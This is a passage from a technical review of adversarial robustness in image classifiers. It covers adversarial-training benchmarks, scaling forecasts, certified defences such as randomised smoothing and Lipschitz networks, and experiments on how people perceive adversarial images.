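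A larger β should buy robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using a vision transformer called ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

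Raising β above 3 lowered both. Earlier work had found that a β of 5 was best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate this field, so the best value depends on the network.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The next table shows robust accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255. The figures come from RobustBench, except the last row, which is Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack result. In a name like WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second the width. Every model also trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

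| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real, unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
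| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Comparing models that differ in one respect helps to separate the causes. The 2020 team also trained WideResNet-70-16 without the extra photographs and got 57.14%, almost nine points lower than with them. Their smaller WideResNet-28-10, trained with the extra photographs, reached 62.76%, so increasing the network's size added about three points. Between 2021 and 2023, robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points with the same network and half as many synthetic images. The main reason is that the 2023 paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a better diffusion model to generate the images.

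Adding more synthetic images also helps, with diminishing returns. Huang and colleagues list 63.96% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images and 67.31% for one trained with 20 million, though the second network also trained three times as long. Long training matters especially for transformers. Wu and colleagues raised ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.52% by tripling the training time. The larger ViT-L/2 improved from 72.17% to 74.97% when trained five times as long.

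Synthetic images help, which is odd because the diffusion models that generated them were trained on the same 50,000 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with a network trained only on synthetic images. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a transformer trained only on synthetic images kept 73.56% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 56.85% for one trained only on real images. Robust overfitting probably explains much of this. A network trained on the same images thousands of times can memorise how to resist attacks on them, but it can't do that with images it is trained on only a few times.

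Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match some of the diffusion model's internal features. Without synthetic images, this raised a WideResNet-34-10's robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. For a ViT-B/2 trained with 50 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

### Which record stands

Some sources give the CIFAR-10 record as 75.28% and others as 74%. The higher figure belongs to MeanSparse, which adds operators to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Bunzel used that figure because his benchmark takes the AutoAttack column from RobustBench. But the leaderboard also lists each model's accuracy under the best known attack. MeanSparse drops to 73.10% when the attacker uses BPDA, described in the previous section, to get around the new operators.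 An April 2026 copy of the leaderboard therefore ranks it second, behind the unmodified network at 73.71%, which its designers round to 74%.

The same thing happened to two other networks. MeanSparse raised one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench shows a rise from 42.67% to 44.78% and then a fall to 42.25%. In all three cases, the modified network was less accurate under the best known attack than the original. The operators seem to have added gradient masking but no real robustness.

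The model from Wu and colleagues is not on that copy of the leaderboard, but its 74.97% is higher than the top entry's 73.71%. The model is an ordinary adversarially trained network, without the added operators that made MeanSparse look stronger, so there is no particular reason to distrust the result. An adaptive attack could still lower it a little.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised defence that uses no adversarial training. RobustBench excludes models whose answers vary from run to run, so this result is not directly comparable with the records there. The test averaged gradients over 20 random draws, but the earlier experiments on diffusion purifiers showed that even an averaged attack can easily make a randomised defence look stronger than it is.

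Weak tests can also inflate smaller improvements. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to weaken signals the attacker could exploit. The network's accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under the stronger AutoAttack.

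### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further larger networks and datasets could take CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, more than 200 runs in all, and fitted the test loss with a formula of the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited in size. In the fitted version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

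According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

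The team forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. They put human accuracy at about 90% too. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for their best model.

This forecast extends the fitted curve across almost nine powers of ten, so it is only a rough guide. The team's fitting methods disagree at 10²⁵ operations. For a given type of synthetic data, one gives a loss of 0.50, while another gives 0.61 and a minimum possible loss of 0.56. All the networks were WideResNets, and the later success of transformers shows that a different design can change the curve. Still, the forecast makes it implausible that scaling up the 2024 method alone will solve the problem.

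### Attacked images that people misread

The plateau might reflect a flaw in the test. To find out, three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. If people would also correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 did the same task and, under the same assumption, would score 85.31%.

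The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning the attack had left no recognisable object of the original class. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a different object. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

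The one-in-ten figure is weak evidence. It comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study. They also misread more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and sometimes unclear, so the perturbations did not cause all of their errors. The attack targeted the model, so the result doesn't show how well people would classify images designed to fool them. Still, 727 invalid images out of 10,000 are enough to make a perfect score on the standard test meaningless.

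### ImageNet

For ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Wang and colleagues scaled adversarial training to more than a billion web images. These have captions instead of class labels, so the team trained the image encoder to match each attacked image with its caption, as CLIP does with unaltered images. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

| Network | Largest training set | Clean | Robust |
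|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

A larger network gained little without more data. The runs with more data also lasted longer, but switching to ImageNet-21K still added 1.4 points in a separate comparison that kept the training length fixed. The team's largest model, with a billion weights, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. The previous best under AutoAttack was 59.6%, and the new model took about 12 times as much computation.

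Most robust ImageNet models are far smaller and weaker. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested models from RobustBench on 1,000 pictures. Typical results were 49.6% for a transformer with 104 million weights and 53.6% for a convolutional network with 50 million. Synthetic pictures help here too. Huang and colleagues raised one network's result from 49.40% to 54.34% by adding four million of them.

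### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel worked this out for 186 models. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets.

| Test | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar design | Exact matches only |
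|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

The first comparison overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. The other two are fairer but may understate the reduction. Many of the robust models were trained on millions of synthetic pictures that weren't used to train their ordinary counterparts, and those pictures also raise clean accuracy.

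The averages also include many old models. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The same design, adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the adversarially trained network gets 234 fewer right when none are attacked and 6,731 more right when all are. On these figures, it makes fewer mistakes overall once an attacker alters more than about 3.4% of the pictures.

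### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Theorists disagree about whether a robust model has to be less accurate. The argument that it does starts from the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. Suppose an animal's shape indicates the right class in 90% of pictures and a faint texture does so in all of them, but an attacker can reverse the texture within the budget. A classifier that relies on the texture has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that relies on shape has 90% for both. However much training data it has, no classifier can have 100% clean accuracy and any robustness, because it would have to follow the texture whenever the two disagree, and the attacker can always reverse the texture.

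The opposing argument is that real photographs may not be like this. If shape alone always determined the class, a classifier could ignore texture without losing accuracy. People recognise most of these objects without using such faint patterns, which suggests that robust features carry nearly all of the information. On this view, current models lose accuracy because robust features are harder to learn and need more data or larger networks.

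*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the way robustness is defined. It argues that a model should not have to give the same output for every image within the perturbation budget, because the correct probabilities may themselves change slightly from one image to the next. The training method based on this idea has had modest results on RobustBench. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way has 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and 0.3 points higher robust accuracy than another trained with the same number of synthetic images. With WideResNet-70-16, clean accuracy is half a point higher, but robust accuracy is almost a point lower.

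The evidence so far favours the second view, at least in part. Since 2019, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together as datasets and networks grew, which would be impossible if models were already at a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues' robust transformer has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a smaller network, but lower than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 models, which reach 99.5%. Some of the remaining gap could be permanent, but no experiment has yet shown how much.

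### Attacks the model did not train on

Adversarial training rewards a network only for resisting the perturbations used in training, but the protection partly carries over to other norms as a by-product. Huang and colleagues report that the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, which was trained on L∞ attacks, has 69.78% robust accuracy under an L2 budget of 0.5. According to Wu and colleagues, the leading WideResNet-70-16 on the L2 leaderboard scores 84.97%. Progress under one norm doesn't guarantee progress under the other. A modified version of the L∞-trained network raised L∞ accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%, but its L2 accuracy fell to 68.71%.

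Scale improves this kind of protection on ImageNet. The table shows three models from Wang and colleagues' comparison, all trained only against L∞ attacks. They were tested with attack budgets of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1.

| Model | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L, 104 million weights | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, 198 million | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
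| ViT-g/14, one billion | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Even the largest model is much weaker against L1 attacks. The earlier tests of sparse attacks showed that recolouring 20 pixels can defeat an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network almost completely.

Robust accuracy also falls as the budget grows. Huang and colleagues list 94.35% clean accuracy for ViT-B/2, 91.10% at 2/255 and 71.31% at 8/255. The model loses about 1.6 points per colour step up to 2/255 and an average of 3.3 per step from there to 8/255. If it kept losing 3.3 points per step beyond its training budget, it would score about 45% at 16/255, the budget that attacks on commercial multimodal models usually need. The true figure could well be lower, since the loss per step was increasing.

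Attacks without a norm limit test whether a model has learned anything more general. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered pictures with semi-transparent geometric patterns. Six people choosing among ten classes labelled more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every pattern strength tested. The team then fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with patterns added to half of the pictures. The networks learned to cope with new pattern shapes but not with new colours. Developers who use adversarial training therefore have to predict the attack fairly precisely, and they lose much of the protection if they are wrong.

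## Guarantees that no small change can alter the answer

The robust accuracies reported so far count the images on which particular attacks failed, so a stronger attack could lower them. Certified defences prove that no adversarial image, even one that known attacks would miss, exists within a stated distance of the original picture, called the certified radius.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and that have a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because a certification method may fail to find a proof for an image that is safe. The true robust accuracy lies between this limit and the accuracy under attack.

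### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, which means that each colour value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn this vote into a guarantee under the L2 norm:

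1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, classify them and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a random noisy copy gets this label. The procedure allows at most a 0.1% chance that the true probability is lower than p.
4. If p is above one-half, return the label with a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

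Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The general formula also uses the probability of the second most common label:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is a lower bound on the top label's probability, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the shorter formula in step 4.

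Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, so that p is 0.99. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing a single value from 0 to full brightness has an L2 norm of 1, which is within the radius, but changing two values that much would exceed it. The noise is far larger than the perturbations covered by the guarantee, since it typically shifts each value by about half the brightness range.

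### Why the vote gives a guarantee

A perturbation of length d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The majority label stays the same as long as more than half of the moved cloud still gets it. In the example, the defender knows only that the classifier gives this label to at least 99% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore worked out which classifier consistent with that fact would give the label to the smallest share of the moved cloud.

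Such a classifier can give other labels to 1% of the original cloud. The label's share falls most if that 1% lies where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original, at the far end in the direction of the perturbation. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, 2.33 standard deviations from the image. Moving the cloud by d brings its centre d/σ standard deviations closer to this boundary, so the label's share falls to Φ(2.33 − d/σ).

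| Length of the perturbation | Smallest possible share for the original label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

Every other classifier with the same starting share does at least this well. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size or design, and gradient masking can't inflate the result. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

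### How much noise to add

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, so no image can reach a certified radius of 1 when σ = 0.25.

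The best noise level differs from image to image, but a defender can't simply choose it for each one, because an attacker might alter the image to change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by using a second smoothed model to choose the level. That choice has its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of that and the classifier's. The method handles a wider range of radii than a single noise level can, but on ImageNet, an off-the-shelf system with σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images at every reported radius up to 1.5.

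### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy pictures because it wasn't trained on any. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form a single classifier, to which the formula applies.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a publicly available diffusion model and classifier without training either further. On ImageNet, the combination certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for an earlier system with a specially trained denoiser and 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. The classifier's clean accuracy fell from 88.6% without noise to 82.8% with noise of σ = 0.25.

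They ran the diffusion model for only one step. The usual long sequence of steps, as in diffusion purification, produces sharper pictures but can invent details that turn the object into something else. One step also takes much less computation, which matters when the model has to process thousands of copies of each image.

Training the diffusion model on many noise levels seems to help too. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 72.3% of images correctly after a standard diffusion model had cleaned them, but only 60.1% after cleaning by a model trained on that noise level alone. The system lost its advantage over earlier methods at large radii. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, while several earlier methods reached 20% or more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models add content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is very strong.

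*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trained the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. For each training picture, the method searched for noise that made the cleaned copy especially misleading, then trained the classifier on that copy. On ImageNet, this certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, compared with 68% and 59% in the same test for fine-tuning on copies with ordinary random noise. The test used only 100 images, so the 74% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

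### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the fastest rate at which its output can change. If two images are a distance d apart, a network's lists of scores for them are at most L · d apart. Changing the label requires closing the gap between the two highest scores, so a known L gives a certified radius under the L2 norm:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

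The √2 is there because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other. If the list of scores moves a distance of 1, the gap between those two scores can shrink by up to √2.

For the two-pixel classifier from earlier, L is about 4.62 and "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0. The certified radius is 1.0 / (1.41 × 4.62), or 0.15. The nearest image that produces a tie is 0.28 away, so the certificate is correct but covers only about half of the safe distance.

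A large lead does not give a useful guarantee if the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is large or unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary network that labelled a CIFAR-10 picture with a lead of 10.2. An attack eliminated that lead within a distance of about 0.07. For the same picture, a Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

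Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually much too high. Ten layers that can each double a distance give an L of 1,024, even if the network never stretches any distance that much. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They also need a training loss that rewards a large lead, since otherwise the certified radii would be correct but close to zero.

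These constraints long kept such networks small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion weights with a training method that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every update, apart from small numerical errors. It also replaced convolutions with shifts of the network's internal values, which preserve distances exactly. The resulting network reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Standard transformers don't fit this approach, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

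Randomised smoothing also works by limiting a rate of change. Brau and colleagues point out that, for any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability under noise can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the earlier example, this value starts at 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the image must move a distance of at least 1.16 before the value reaches 0 and the label loses its majority.

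### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates the range of possible values after every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the label. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the two-pixel classifier's "cat" score lies between 2.3 and 3.3 and its "dog" score between 1.4 and 2.2, which proves that the answer stays "cat". At 0.15 the ranges overlap and the proof fails, although the label can't actually change below 0.2. The proof fails because the method compares the lowest "cat" score, which needs a dark left pixel, with the highest "dog" score, which needs the same pixel to be bright. Such errors accumulate in deep networks.

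More exact methods split the problem into many smaller cases, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that these methods can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Developers therefore include the calculated bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns to keep them narrow. All recent leading methods of this kind use *interval bound propagation*, the simple version in the example, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Many also train on adversarial images, because training on the bounds alone lowers clean accuracy too much.

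### The best certified results

The table gives leading results from papers published in 2025 and 2026. The figures for bound propagation come from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Papers on Lipschitz networks often use an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
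|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | Bound propagation (STAPS) | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Bound propagation (SABR) | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
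| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Newer results aren't always higher. Carlini and colleagues had already reached 65.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5 in 2022, with 91.2% clean accuracy, after fine-tuning a larger classifier. At the standard L∞ budget of 8/255, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports 40.39% certified accuracy for a Lipschitz network designed for that norm.

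Adversarially trained networks reach about 75% accuracy at 8/255 when researchers test them with attacks. Loose proofs explain little of the gap between this and the certified figure, since the SABR network in the table kept 35.7% accuracy under attack, almost the same as its certified figure. The network itself is weak because making it easy to verify greatly reduced its accuracy.

On ImageNet, smoothing does far better than Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. Part of its lead probably comes from using classifiers pretrained on much larger image collections, whereas Hu and colleagues used only ImageNet.

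Smoothing takes much longer to run than a Lipschitz network, which produces both a label and its certified radius in one pass. Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies on one consumer graphics card, and 23 seconds for their own method. Cohen and colleagues reported that 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on older hardware. A system that needs only the label can use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds in their tests, but their system abstained on 12% of images with that many copies, compared with 1% when it used 10,000.

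### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to one norm, though it sometimes implies a smaller guarantee under another. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an L2 norm of at most 0.43, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers it. Carlini and colleagues' 65.5% certified accuracy therefore also holds for L∞ at 2/255 and is higher than the bound-propagation result in the table. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that earlier researchers achieved state-of-the-art L∞ results by converting L2 guarantees this way.

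The conversion is much less useful at the standard budgets. Covering a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues' method certifies only 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75. Covering 4/255 on ImageNet requires a radius of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the smoothing results above.

Patches and rotations usually fall far outside any certified radius. A sticker covering 5% of an ImageNet picture changes about 7,500 values, and if each changes by 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the L2 norm of the change is 26. A slight rotation that changes 1% of the values by 0.1 has a norm of 3.9. The model may still classify such images correctly, but a certificate for small perturbations doesn't guarantee it.

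Even within the certified radius, an attacker may be able to stop a smoothed classifier from answering. Cohen and colleagues explain that a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so the classifier abstains most of the time. Abstaining could be as harmful as a wrong label for a car that has to read a sign.

The software that computes the certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable errors in the published code for one Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificates allowed. Some programs estimate L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

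A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a model mistakes a dog for a cat, the certificate only guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes these mistakes because researchers know the correct labels of their test images, but a system in use has no correct labels to check against. Even an image of static that the model labels a lion can have a certified radius.

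## What these images do to human viewers

Experiments since 2018 show that adversarial images can affect people as well as models, although descriptions of these images usually assume that people see only an ordinary photograph or plain static. People can pick up some information from the static when asked the right question, and small perturbations shift their choices in the same direction as a model's. Most of these effects are tiny, and the one very large effect came from much bigger changes to the image.

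### Matching static to a label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people on the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. In one experiment, participants saw eight images that looked like television static. On each trial, a label such as "robin" appeared with five photographs of robins, and participants picked the image that best matched the label. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and 81% of participants did better. Participants also matched each of the eight images to its label more often than chance.

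The team recruited 200 people online for this test and analysed 167, leaving out those who didn't finish or who typically answered in under a second. Including everyone did not change the conclusion. Participants were more accurate on the last trial than on the first, which Zhou and Firestone attribute to practice. They could also have improved by elimination, since the same eight images stayed on screen throughout.

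Other experiments used patterned fooling images, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and the 3D objects designed by Athalye and colleagues. In most of these experiments, participants guessed which label a machine had given the image. The table also includes the average agreement with the machine, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

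| Images | Options | Observers above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
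| 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Although 81% of participants beat chance, participants correctly matched an average of 2.3 of the eight static images. Someone guessing would match one on average.

### What a forced choice shows

Counting the people who beat chance makes weak agreement look strong. Dujmović and colleagues explain that, in the test with 48 labels, participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on exactly one were counted too. By this rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of that test matched the machine on half of the images or more.

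The same rule would be almost as easy to pass by guessing with the static images. A random guesser has a 39% chance of matching exactly one of the eight and a 26% chance of matching two or more, so about 46% of guessers would pass. The observed 81% is well above that, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appears.

In a forced-choice test, participants must pick a label even if they see nothing in the image. Their choices can show that the image makes one label more plausible than the others, but not that anyone would think of a robin, for example, without being given the word. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a "Cannot tell" button, which helps separate recognition from lucky guesses.

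Zhou and Firestone also doubt that their participants recognised most of the images. They compare the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. A standard classifier can't make this distinction because it has to pick one of its labels. They argue that forcing people to do the same makes the comparison fairer. But the classifier picks from 1,000 labels and is often 99% confident, while people had at most 48 options and rarely agreed on one.

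### Harder alternatives and new static

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. One patterned image, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. When the other labels are chosen at random, "volcano" may be the only option that fits the curve. The team therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" alongside "volcano", because they could all fit.

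Participants chose one of four labels for each of ten images. They agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random and 28.5% of the time when those labels were chosen to compete with the network's, compared with 25% expected by chance. The network had all 1,000 labels available and gave its own label more than 99% confidence.

Agreement between people and the network depended just as much on the choice of image. Nguyen and colleagues evolved several images for each class, and some resembled the class far more than others. When Dujmović and colleagues used the least convincing image for each class, agreement fell below chance, even though the network was equally confident in those images' labels. In the original test with 48 labels, 21 of the 48 images were at or below chance, while a few, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like the object.

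The researchers also made new static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. Two hundred people tried to pick the right image out of three. They did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single image. Static evolved to fool a digit classifier gave the same result.

People can decipher some static images, but not static in general. Zhou and Firestone noticed that their static images often contained a small object-like shape near the centre. The evolutionary search may have left faint visible structure that was unnecessary for the gradient method, though neither study tested this.

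### Photographs shown for a sixteenth of a second

Perturbed photographs are a different problem because the original object is still plainly visible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made recognition difficult by showing each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. The 38 participants then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

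The team optimised each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once. Some or all of these networks had an added first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does, so that the attack would not rely on detail people can't see. The perturbation limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and the changes were visible on the screen.

Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so the control used the same perturbation turned upside down. This kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the photograph. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the upright version fooled them on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an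 experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, in which the increase in errors was between 4 and 9 percentage points.

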